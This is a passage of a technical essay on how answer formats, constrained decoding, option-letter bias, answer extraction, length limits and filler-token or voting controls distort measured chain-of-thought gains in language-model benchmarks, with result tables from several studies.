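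Scores for the same reasoning can differ by several points depending on the requested answer format. If the chain-of-thought and direct conditions use different formats, the measured gain includes the effect of that difference.

### Is the prompt or the decoder to blame?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate the two in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning questions came from MATH-500, GPQA and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. The scoring accepted correct answers even when the model broke the format, so the losses were not simply a penalty for formatting errors.

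For the six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points, even though it raised the share of replies that followed the format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Lee and colleagues then tested every combination of open-weight model, benchmark and format, with and without constrained decoding. Of these 144 combinations, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and only 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains. Losses were most common on MATH-500 (40 of 48 combinations) and rare on GPQA (6 of 48).

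The requested format affects the measured gain partly because it changes how much the model writes. In 71% of the pairs, the formatted reply was shorter than the free-text one. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most, whether the reply got longer or shorter.

A format can also make a model reason more. On ZebraLogic, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed with almost no reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies. A form with a reasoning field prevented this, so the model scored higher with the form than in free text. An evaluator who used free text for this model would underestimate how much chain-of-thought can help it.

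### Which models lose accuracy?

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, requesting a format in the prompt raised average accuracy for three closed models that were recent at the time, by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. It lowered the average accuracy of the older GPT-5 nano by 5.2 points.

Constrained decoding still hurt one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59 points on MATH-500 when XML was enforced. It sometimes wrote a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," instead of a result. It didn't have this problem with JSON, possibly because OpenAI had trained it mainly on that format.

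The forms in that experiment had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan tried more demanding ones on the 100 hard MATH problems. The most detailed form asked for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a check, and the final answer. Fan also tested a form with a single reasoning field and one with only an answer field. The next table shows the gain from chain-of-thought over the answer-only form, calculated from the accuracies in these tests.

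| Model | Accuracy with answer-only form | Gain, reasoning in free text | Gain, one reasoning field | Gain, detailed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 39.3 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 5.3 | 4.6 | −17.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.7% | −3.7 | 0.6 | −34.4 |

On the same problems, chain-of-thought helps GPT-4o mini a little in free text but seriously harms its performance in the detailed form. The baseline prompt requests a direct answer but doesn't ensure that the model skips reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 could hardly have solved 90% of these problems without working through them, so it probably reasoned outside the answer field, which would explain why its gains are so small even in free text.

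The detailed form also had much longer instructions, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% with a short chain-of-thought prompt, 53.7% with the prose control and 34.3% with the JSON form. About a third of the loss therefore came from the longer instructions and the rest from the JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead lost accuracy because about half of its replies in the detailed form hit the length limit.

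Fan concludes that a format hurts a model's performance only when the task is already difficult for it. The evidence for the strongest models is limited. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but this difference could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93% with the detailed form, then 60% and 63% in reruns. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, but how well the model performs with such a form remains unclear.

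Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in either experiment when it used a simple form with a single field for its reasoning. A simple form is therefore much less likely to distort the gain, though an evaluator should still check it against free text for each model.

### Option letters

In a multiple-choice test, a direct answer is often a single letter, and some models favour particular letters whatever the question. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case using 4,084 ten-option questions about health data from wearable devices, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. When Llama 3.2 3B answered directly, it chose the same letter 51.5% of the time. With chain-of-thought, its most common letter made up 13.5% of its answers.

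Chain-of-thought can therefore raise a score partly by correcting a model's bias toward one option letter. That part of the gain might vanish if the model gave its direct answers in words. Llama's accuracy rose only from 17.9% to 19.6%, because it could rarely identify the right answer even without the bias. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 19.6 points on the same test, but its most common letter made up only 14.5% of its direct answers, so letter bias probably explains little of that gain.

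Letter bias is more misleading when the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. For example, a model that always guesses C on a ten-option test, without regard to the question, scores 30% if C is correct for 30% of the questions. If chain-of-thought prompting makes it guess evenly among the letters instead, it scores about 10%. The 20-point drop makes written reasoning look harmful, although the model was only guessing in both conditions.

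The standard control is to put each question's options in a random order and use that order in both conditions, so that a letter the model tends to pick is no more likely to be correct than any other. A more thorough version repeats each question with the correct answer in each position in turn and averages the results.

Any solved examples in the prompt need shuffling too. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test from random words, with four options per question and a "correct" answer chosen at random. Guessing should score 25%, but some models scored above 95%. The correct answers in the prompt's five solved examples followed a pattern of positions, and the models copied it.

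Shuffling stops letter bias from inflating a score, but a model that always answers C will still miss questions it could have got right. An evaluator can measure this effect by removing the letters. Nowak and colleagues put a dash before every option, had the model write out its chosen answer in full, and used a second model to match that answer to the list. On the random-word test, this lowered the typical score of every model, in several cases almost to 25%. On real benchmarks, accuracy fell only slightly and varied much less with the order of the options.

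If the gain from chain-of-thought shrinks when dashes replace the option letters, the difference roughly measures how much of the gain came from correcting the model's bias toward certain letters. With dashes, the length limit on a forced direct-answer baseline has to fit the longest option, because the model must write out the option instead of a letter.

### Reason first, format afterwards

The safest rule is to request the same final-answer format in both conditions, let the model reason in ordinary text, and do any formatting in a second step. If the answer is a number or a letter, a shared convention such as Ariel and colleagues' answer box may make the second step unnecessary.

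For a more complicated format, the model can first reply in free text and a second call can convert that reply, which recovers most of the lost accuracy. In Fan's experiment, this restored 80% of the accuracy Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost to the detailed form and 87% of what GPT-4o mini had lost. Lee and colleagues compared one call with two for 72 combinations of open-weight model, benchmark and format. Two calls were significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 2, with an average improvement of 6.8 points.

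The model must not attempt the problem again in the second call. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the second prompt still contained the task, and some models scored higher than they had in free text. Olmo 3.1 32B, for instance, scored 8 points higher on GPQA. The formatted answers may have been easier to extract, but the model may also have corrected some of them.

Correcting answers during conversion would bring reasoning back into the direct-answer baseline. The evaluator should therefore give the second call only the first reply, without the question, and use the same conversion prompt in both conditions. The evaluator can then read a sample of the converted answers to check whether any changed.

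Nguyen and colleagues report that a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens. They also tested letting the model reason freely and switching on constrained decoding only when it is ready to write the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

If a product needs JSON in a single call, the format should put the reasoning field before the answer field. The measured gain applies only to that format, because a different one could change the gain.

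## How do answer extraction and length limits distort the result?

Answer extraction has more chances to fail on a long chain of thought than on a short direct answer. If extraction errors are more common in one condition than the other, they change the measured gain.

### How an extractor works

Most extractors search the reply for a pattern. Four rules are common, and many evaluators combine them:

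- The prompt tells the model to end with a phrase such as "Final answer:", and the extractor takes whatever follows it.
- The prompt asks for the answer in a box, and the extractor takes the contents.
- The extractor takes the last number in the reply, or the last option letter that stands alone.
- If one rule finds nothing, the extractor falls back on a looser one.

Each rule can fail on a long reply. The answer to the cafeteria problem from the first section is 9. If a chain of thought ends "so there are 9 apples, 6 of them new", the last-number rule records 6. If the model writes "Final answer: 3", then adds the missing new apples and writes "Final answer: 9", an extractor that stops at the first match records 3. With option letters, a loose rule can extract option A from "A court would disagree".

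When a length limit cuts off a chain of thought, a strict extraction rule finds no answer and reports a failure. A rule that falls back to the last number in the output returns an intermediate result instead, so the failure looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports this problem in its own experiment, which tested small open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. The scoring rule counted a reply as correct if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. When the right answer is B, this rule accepts "B" but rejects a chain of thought that ends "Therefore, the answer is B".

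Across five models, average accuracy was between 70.5% and 89.7% with four prompts that did not ask for reasoning. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it was between 9.8% and 19.8%. Changing only the scoring rule reversed most of the drop. The low scores alone suggested a scoring problem, because guessing among four options would score about 25%, and a model that scores well below that has usually given answers that the extractor could not read.

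### When the reply is cut off

A length limit cuts off more answers on some tasks than on others. Sprague and colleagues recorded where in each reply their extractor found the answer. On a set of puzzles about assigning people to jobs, GPT-4o's answer began on average 8 characters into a direct reply and 2,698 characters into a chain of thought, or about 670 tokens at roughly four characters per token. On GSM8K, the answer began after 1,035 characters, or about 260 tokens. A limit of 512 tokens would leave room for the typical GSM8K solution but cut off the typical puzzle solution, so chain-of-thought prompting would seem to fail on the puzzles.

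Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so a length limit removes more answers from harder benchmarks. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The models could reason first but had to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. For Gemma-3 27B, the extractor found no answer in 0.2% of replies on GSM8K and in 33% (10 of 30) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

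Truncation is a likely cause, but an answer can also be missing because the model left out the requested phrase. To count how many unparseable replies were correct, the team used a large language model to compare each one with the known answer. Only 1 of Gemma's 10 unparseable replies was correct, compared with 15 of Ministral-3 14B's 28 on the same 30 problems. Ministral had often solved the problem but presented the answer in the wrong way, so a higher length limit alone would not have fixed its score.

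Most model interfaces report why a reply ended, so an evaluator can count the replies that hit the length limit. The evaluator should rerun those questions with a higher limit before comparing accuracies. Truncation also matters in a dispute about long puzzles, which the next section covers.

### Reading probabilities instead of text

Some evaluators avoid extraction on multiple-choice questions by taking the option letter that the model rates most probable as the first token of its reply. This method always produces an answer and needs only one token.

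First-token scoring cannot score an answer that follows reasoning, because a chain of thought begins with a word such as "To" or "First" and the letter probabilities at that point come before any reasoning. Even for direct answers, the method can record a different answer from the one the model would write. Suppose the probabilities for the first token are 90% for "The", 2% for "A" and 1% for "C". First-token scoring records A, although the model might write "The answer is C".

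Scoring direct answers by probability and chains of thought by their text is therefore risky. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a related method, in which they added each possible answer to the prompt and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Averaged over all their models, this method scored 39.9% on MMLU. When the models wrote out their answers, they scored 59.4% if asked for the final answer alone and 62.0% if allowed to reason first. The apparent gain from reasoning is 22.1 points over the probability method but only 2.6 points over written direct answers.

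Some models may have reasoned even when asked for only the answer, so 2.6 points could be too low. But on GSM8K the same two prompts gave scores of 43.1% and 73.6%, which suggests that the request suppressed a good deal of reasoning.

Probabilities can still provide a fair comparison if the evaluator reads them at the same point in both conditions. For chain-of-thought, the evaluator waits for the model to finish its reasoning, adds "The answer is", and reads the probability of each answer letter as the next token. For direct answering, the evaluator adds the same words straight after the question.

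### How far off can the gain be?

The share of unparseable outputs limits how much damage they can do. Let A be the measured accuracy and u the share of outputs that are unparseable and count as wrong. If none of them contained a correct answer, the true accuracy is A. If all of them did, it is A + u. So:

A ≤ true accuracy ≤ A + u

Now let the subscript c stand for chain-of-thought and d for direct answers. The true gain is lowest if every unparseable direct answer was correct and every unparseable chain of thought was wrong, and highest in the opposite case:

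A<sub>c</sub> − A<sub>d</sub> − u<sub>d</sub> ≤ true gain ≤ A<sub>c</sub> − A<sub>d</sub> + u<sub>c</sub>

Sprague and colleagues, who found that chain-of-thought helps mostly with mathematics and logic, published accuracies and the share of unparseable answers for 14 models. They adjusted their prompts and extractors to keep that share at about 15% or less. The next table applies the formula to some of their results from prompts without worked examples, with the unparseable shares in brackets.

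| Model and benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Direct answer | Measured gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 85.6% (10.5%) | 37.0% (0.0%) | 48.6 | 48.6 to 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 85.4% (0.7%) | 18.5% (2.5%) | 66.9 | 64.4 to 67.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% (0.0%) | 82.6% (10.0%) | 10.7 | 0.7 to 10.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 83.9% (0.7%) | 75.3% (10.7%) | 8.6 | −2.1 to 9.3 |
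| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 68.5% (8.6%) | 74.9% (1.1%) | −6.4 | −7.5 to 2.2 |

The two Llama models appear equally accurate on GSM8K when they reason, but the larger one gave far more unparseable replies. When worked examples were added to the prompt, its unparseable share fell to 0.1% and its accuracy rose to 96.1%, exactly the upper bound for the earlier run. Adding the examples raised the smaller model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, so they seem to have helped the larger model mainly by showing it how to present its answer. The ranges for the two models' gains from chain-of-thought do not overlap, so the smaller model still gained more.

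On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2 7B had the largest shares of unparseable direct answers and also the largest gains from chain-of-thought prompting. None of the other twelve models gained more than 4.0 points, so much of the gain for these two may come from direct answers that the extractor missed.

The last row overstates how much reasoning harms common sense. When worked examples cut the share of chain-of-thought replies that couldn't be parsed to 1.8%, the loss shrank from 6.4 points to 2.5.

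These ranges depend on how the evaluator treats unparseable outputs. Sprague and colleagues say they counted these outputs as wrong in the GSM8K runs with worked examples, and the table assumes the same rule throughout. On two logic datasets, they replaced each unparseable output with a random guess. Guessing among k options adds about u ÷ k to the measured accuracy, so both ends of the range for true accuracy move down by that amount.

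The formula also assumes that the scorer correctly judges every extracted answer, which is often false. For example, it may fail to match "2.00" with "2". A low share of unparseable replies therefore doesn't prove that the scores are right. On MMLU-Pro, only 4.3% of Qwen-3 32B's replies were unparseable, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that its measured accuracy was 37.7 points too low. Nearly all of that error came from extracted answers that the scorer had misjudged. Errors can also raise scores, as on GPQA, where Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points too high.

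### Failures that look like task effects

If extraction failed equally often everywhere, it would distort all gains in a similar way. In practice, the rate varies widely between tasks, even for one model with one rule. These are the results for Llama-3 3B in the same study:

| Benchmark | Unparseable replies | Accuracy lost because of them |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 5.2% | 4.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.1% | 6.5 points |
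| MMLU | 21.8% | 11.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.4% | 14.0 points |

If an evaluator compared these replies with direct answers that are always easy to extract, extraction failures would cut the measured gain from written reasoning by 4.3 points on ARC-Easy and by 14.0 points on MMLU-Pro. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that written reasoning helps less with harder questions.

About four in five unparseable replies were correct on ARC-Easy, but only about three in ten were correct on MMLU-Pro, so the true accuracy on MMLU-Pro was well below the upper bound. Treating all unparseable replies alike can therefore be misleading.

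Larger models usually made fewer formatting errors, but there were exceptions. On MATH, the extractor found no answer in 92.1% of replies from Llama-3 70B, compared with 18.5% for the 8B version. The larger model's measured accuracy was 73.1 points too low. In a plot of the gain against model size, reasoning would appear to stop working at 70 billion parameters.

An extraction failure can even be specific to one wording of the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to state how confident they were in each answer. With one version of the original prompt, their program could read a confidence figure in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a sentiment benchmark. With other wordings, across the five benchmarks, it could read between 29% and 100%. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this failure.

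### Does reasoning harm legal judgement?

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine models and found that chain-of-thought prompting had opposite effects on two legal tasks. Answer extraction may explain much of the difference. On ContractNLI, the model reads a contract clause and decides whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. On CaseHOLD, the model reads part of a court opinion with a citation removed and chooses the matching legal ruling from five options.

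The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to identify the legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles and then answer. Direct replies could have up to 128 tokens and chain-of-thought replies up to 512. The gains on 500 questions per task were as follows:

| Model | CaseHOLD | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.2 | 14.2 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.6 | 43.8 |
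| Llama-3.1-8B | −8.8 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | −17.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −18.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −21.0 | 14.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −25.2 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-A3B | −32.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37.2 | 2.4 |

Nemotron's gain on ContractNLI, the largest of any model, is weak evidence about reasoning. The model scored about 10% with direct answers, while guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Vaddi attributes the low score to replies with no readable label and says the chain-of-thought prompt corrected the model's failure to follow instructions. Without Nemotron, the average gain on ContractNLI falls from 7.4 points to 2.9. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had many unparseable replies on this task, 13.2% across all prompting methods. Excluding both models reduces the average gain to 1.3 points.

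Unparseable outputs are too rare to explain the CaseHOLD losses of 9 to 37 points. For the seven models that lost accuracy, they averaged at most 0.5% over five prompting methods. Even if all of them occurred with chain-of-thought, they would make up less than 3% of the chain-of-thought replies.

But the extractor may have found the wrong letters, because it took the first valid label in each reply. A model that reasons about five options will often discuss option A first, whatever it finally chooses. A reply that hit the 512-token limit would also usually mention some letter before it stopped, so it would count as wrong rather than unparseable. Always picking A would give an accuracy of about 20%. With chain-of-thought, Gemma scored 26% and Qwen2.5-7B 28%.

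Vaddi suggests that most of the models lost track of the multiple-choice format while reasoning and that Haiku did not. The study did not rescore the replies to test this, so it cannot separate poor reasoning from poor extraction. Karmakar and Chatterjee traced an even larger drop on ARC-Challenge to their scoring rule, which makes extraction a serious possible explanation here. Worse reasoning may still account for part of the losses. To measure how much, someone would need to rescore the saved replies by their final answer and rerun any that hit the length limit.

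The CaseHOLD losses apply to a developer who uses the same models, extractor and limits, and direct answers are the better choice in that setup. But the results are much weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at law.

### Strict scoring or content scoring?

Strict scoring credits a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while content scoring credits it in any format. Strict scoring suits a product that can only process that format. A researcher who wants to know how reasoning affects accuracy should use content scoring in both conditions. Reporting both scores is better, because comparing them shows how much of the gain comes from formatting. An evaluator can rescore saved replies without running the tested model again.

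Content scoring usually requires a second model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small one, with 210 million parameters, to judge whether a reply matches the known answer. They compared it with a pattern-matching rule and with a combination that used less compute than the model alone, in which the model judged only the replies the rule could not parse. The table shows how often each method agreed with the large judge.

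| Type of question | Pattern rule | Rule, then small judge | Small judge for every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The combination helped only a little because it kept the rule's wrong verdicts on answers the rule had found. The small judge had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the large judge's verdicts, but general-purpose models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also did well without that training. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate, so this kind of checking can take fairly little compute.

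The large judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 replies. Of the 80 disagreements, 22% involved long replies in which several valid steps or partial answers led the judge to err. Such errors matter for this comparison because chains of thought are longer than direct answers. A judge with access to the correct answer might mark a chain of thought correct because it mentions that answer, even if it ends with a different one.

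A safer method is to use the second model only to copy the final answer from the reply, and to compare it with the known answer in a separate step. The second model should receive the reply without the known answer and, as with the format conversion in the previous section, without the question.

People should check some of the results, whichever scoring method the evaluator chooses. The most useful replies to read are those that two methods, such as a pattern rule and a judge, score differently, along with a random sample of those they score the same. The sample should include both conditions, because a scorer can be accurate on direct answers but poor on chains of thought. Human readers also make mistakes, which caused 19% of the disagreements in the study above, so a second reader should check the difficult cases.

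### Should failures count as wrong?

Some outputs will have no answer under any scoring method. Counting them as wrong gives the accuracy a user would experience. Excluding them, by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of parseable outputs, seems fairer to the model and can change the conclusion. On GPQA, Sprague and colleagues measured 23.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with direct answers and 21.0% with chain-of-thought, a loss of 2.7 points. But 15.0% of its chain-of-thought outputs were unparseable, compared with 0.7% of its direct answers. If both accuracies count unparseable outputs as wrong, excluding them gives 23.9% for direct answers and 24.7% for chain-of-thought, a gain of 0.8 points. All of these scores are close to guessing, so neither result is much evidence about reasoning.

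Excluding responses without an extractable answer also biases the comparison when most of them are to hard questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and gets 50 right. With chain-of-thought, it gets 60 right, but the length limit cuts it off on the 20 hardest questions. Counting those 20 as wrong gives a gain of 10 points. Excluding them only from the chain-of-thought condition raises its accuracy to 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the gain to 25 points.

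Much of that larger gain comes from comparing an easier set of questions with the full set. The evaluator can instead remove the same 20 questions from both conditions. If the model had got 48 of the remaining 80 right when answering directly, its direct accuracy on them would be 60% and the gain would be 15 points. This comparison is fair, but it applies only to questions the model could finish within the limit.

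Counting failures as wrong is therefore the better default, as long as the evaluator reports the share of unparseable and truncated answers for each condition. Readers can then calculate the range of possible accuracy differences between the conditions. If that range includes zero, the evaluator should fix answer extraction or raise the length limit before deciding whether reasoning helped.

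## Is the gain due to the reasoning or to the extra computation?

Even when the format is the same and the scoring is accurate, chain-of-thought still has the advantage of extra computation, because the model does another round of computation for each additional token it writes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks. A chain of thought averaged 197 tokens for one model and 245 for the other, while a direct answer took about one.

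Chain-of-thought prompting might therefore score higher because the written steps are useful, or because the model performs about 200 extra rounds of computation before it answers. If the extra computation causes the gain, a developer may be able to provide it more cheaply or quickly.

### Four controls

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can add conditions that keep part of what chain-of-thought provides and remove the rest.

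| Control | What the model does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among direct answers | Answers many times without reasoning; the most common answer counts | Whether the same budget works as well without reasoning |
| Filler tokens | Reads or writes meaningless text, such as dots, before answering | Whether extra computation helps without any written steps |
| Reasoning after the answer | Answers first, then explains | Whether a request to reason, or worked examples, help on their own |
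| Another problem's reasoning | Reads a solution to a different question before answering | Whether the steps have to be about this question |

Wei and colleagues tested filler tokens and reasoning written after the answer in their original 2022 experiments. On GSM8K, both scored about the same as direct answering, which suggested that the gain came from the content of steps written before the answer.

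The evaluator should delete the final result from pasted reasoning before giving it to the model. If the reasoning comes from another problem, the model may copy that problem's answer, so accuracy can fall below the direct baseline for a reason unrelated to computation. Shuffling the steps of the correct solution can instead inflate accuracy, because the right answer may still be among them.

### Voting at equal cost

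To compare chain-of-thought with a vote using the same amount of computation, the evaluator first has to choose how to measure it. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) considered the number of calls, the number of tokens and the price, and recommended counting all tokens, including those in the prompt.

Whether the prompt is counted once or for every answer can greatly change the number of direct answers in the vote. Suppose a prompt has 150 tokens, a chain of thought 205 and a direct answer 5. If the model reads the prompt once and then produces many answers from it, one chain of thought uses as many tokens as 41 direct answers. If every answer needs a separate call that processes the prompt again, one chain of thought uses about as many tokens as two direct answers.

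Taking a vote among more answers helps only on questions where the model's most likely answer is already correct. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among 41 independent answers is right about 90% of the time, but if it is correct only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 10% of the time. If chain-of-thought beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation, the written steps provide a benefit that repeated answering does not.

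Wang and colleagues compared chain-of-thought with voting against six more elaborate reasoning methods, including debates between several copies of a model, on five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and questions that combine facts. Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Under the same limits, chain-of-thought with voting usually matched or beat the elaborate methods, so much of their reported advantage had come from extra computation. One exception was the number puzzle Game of 24, on which GPT-4 did much better with a method that explores a tree of partial solutions.

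The original study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) repeated the comparison with paired confidence intervals for seven methods, two benchmarks and two models. No method beat repeated sampling when both used the same amount of computation, and in six comparisons the method was significantly worse.

Both studies took votes among chains of thought, so neither shows how well direct answering would do with the same amount of computation. They do show that a gain from extra computation can easily be mistaken for a gain from a better method, and this could also be true of the gain from chain-of-thought itself.

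### Short reasoning against long reasoning

Several experiments compare long reasoning with short reasoning, although they seem to compare reasoning with no reasoning at equal computation. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to explore a problem at length before writing its solution. In their "NoThinking" condition, they prefilled the exploration block with a sentence stating that the model had finished thinking. The model still wrote a worked solution, as many models do with their reasoning mode switched off, so its reply was not a direct answer.

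NoThinking, the shorter method, did better when tokens were limited. When both methods had to answer after 700 tokens, NoThinking solved 51.3% of the AMC 2023 competition problems, compared with 28.9% for full reasoning. At around 3,500 tokens, full reasoning was usually more accurate on a single attempt.

Ma and colleagues also combined several replies by a vote that gave more weight to confident ones. With the same token limit per reply, NoThinking scored 85.0% on AMC 2023 and full reasoning scored 77.5%. NoThinking led by 3.3 points on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. These leads amount to three questions on AMC and one on each AIME, so they are weak evidence that short reasoning is better, but they suggest that it can do as well as full reasoning.

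Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran a similar comparison on several kinds of task, using the same output limit with the built-in reasoning mode on and off. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with the mode off and 56.9% with it on. The reasoning mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

Most of the difference came from replies that hit the limit. Let F be the share of replies that finish, a the accuracy of those replies and b the accuracy of those cut off. Then:

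accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × b

With reasoning on and a 512-token limit, 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The unfinished replies were correct 31.8% of the time, which brings overall accuracy to 56.9%. The 99.0% overstates how accurate the mode would be without a limit, because replies to easier questions are more likely to finish.

The token limit at which the reasoning mode caught up depended on the task. Among the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, it was about 512 tokens for evaluating true-or-false expressions but over 2,048 for judging causes. At a limit between those two, the reasoning mode would help the same model on the first task and hurt it on the second.

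Two conditions with the same token limit can also use different numbers of tokens. At the 512-token limit, replies averaged 152 tokens with the mode off and 460 with it on. With the tokens used for one long reply, the model could have written three short solutions and put them to a vote.

Guan and colleagues tested the value of additional reasoning more directly with their shortened chains. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had reached its highest measured level, and the full chain was 9.0 points less accurate than that peak. This loss is probably inflated, because the team picked the best point of each chain in hindsight, using only 16 answers per point. Peaks are especially likely to arise by chance on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%. The measured loss there was 17.0 points, compared with 1.8 on MATH-500. It is safer to conclude that most of the later steps left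 accuracy unchanged, so the value of extra tokens depends on where they come in the chain.

### Can meaningless tokens replace reasoning?

Filler tokens provide a more direct test because they add computation without adding reasoning steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite earlier experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but they show that filler can help in principle. They trained models with only 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero, keeping only the last digit of each sum. With 12 items, the models scored 66% when they answered immediately, which is close to chance, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

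The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written solutions whose steps could be done in parallel. Models trained on solutions in which each step depended on earlier results gained nothing from the dots. Dots let a model do more computation in parallel but, unlike written steps, do not let it take more steps in sequence.

Larger models can now use filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics.

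*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models on four kinds of task. The filler was dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and the prompt included five solved examples with the same layout. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
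| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question did not help, so the models seem to have used the extra tokens to work on a question they had already read. To check, the team copied the internal states at the filler positions from the run on one question into the run on a second. This made the first question's answer much more likely, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases on the simplest addition task.

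However, the computation did not look like a hidden chain of thought. On the equations, intermediate results appeared in the same order through the model's layers as when it answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out a solution, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that the benefit varied greatly between models and tasks. They gave 13 models ten solved examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

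| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |

Testing only one kind of filler can give a misleading result. Counting as filler did not help Qwen3-235B on either of these tasks, but all 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in code. For the related Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours cut accuracy on multiplication to almost zero, because the model wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format.

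Filler can also help for reasons other than extra computation on the question. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the team blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. Those tokens could not have contributed computation on the problem, so they must have affected the answer in some other way, perhaps by changing its position or how the model distributes its attention. The gain from filler is therefore only a rough estimate of what extra computation contributes.

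Baherwani and colleagues report that the gains from filler were small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. So for these models and tasks, most of the benefit of chain-of-thought seems to come from what the model writes.

An evaluator who uses this control should try several kinds of filler, place the filler after the question, and include it in any solved examples. The test requires a model that can answer without reasoning, so it can't be used on the flagship models whose reasoning, as Ariel and colleagues note, users can no longer switch off.

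### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) compared models with and without reasoning at equal token budgets, using four puzzles of adjustable size. It found that the effect of reasoning changed direction as the puzzles grew. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on.

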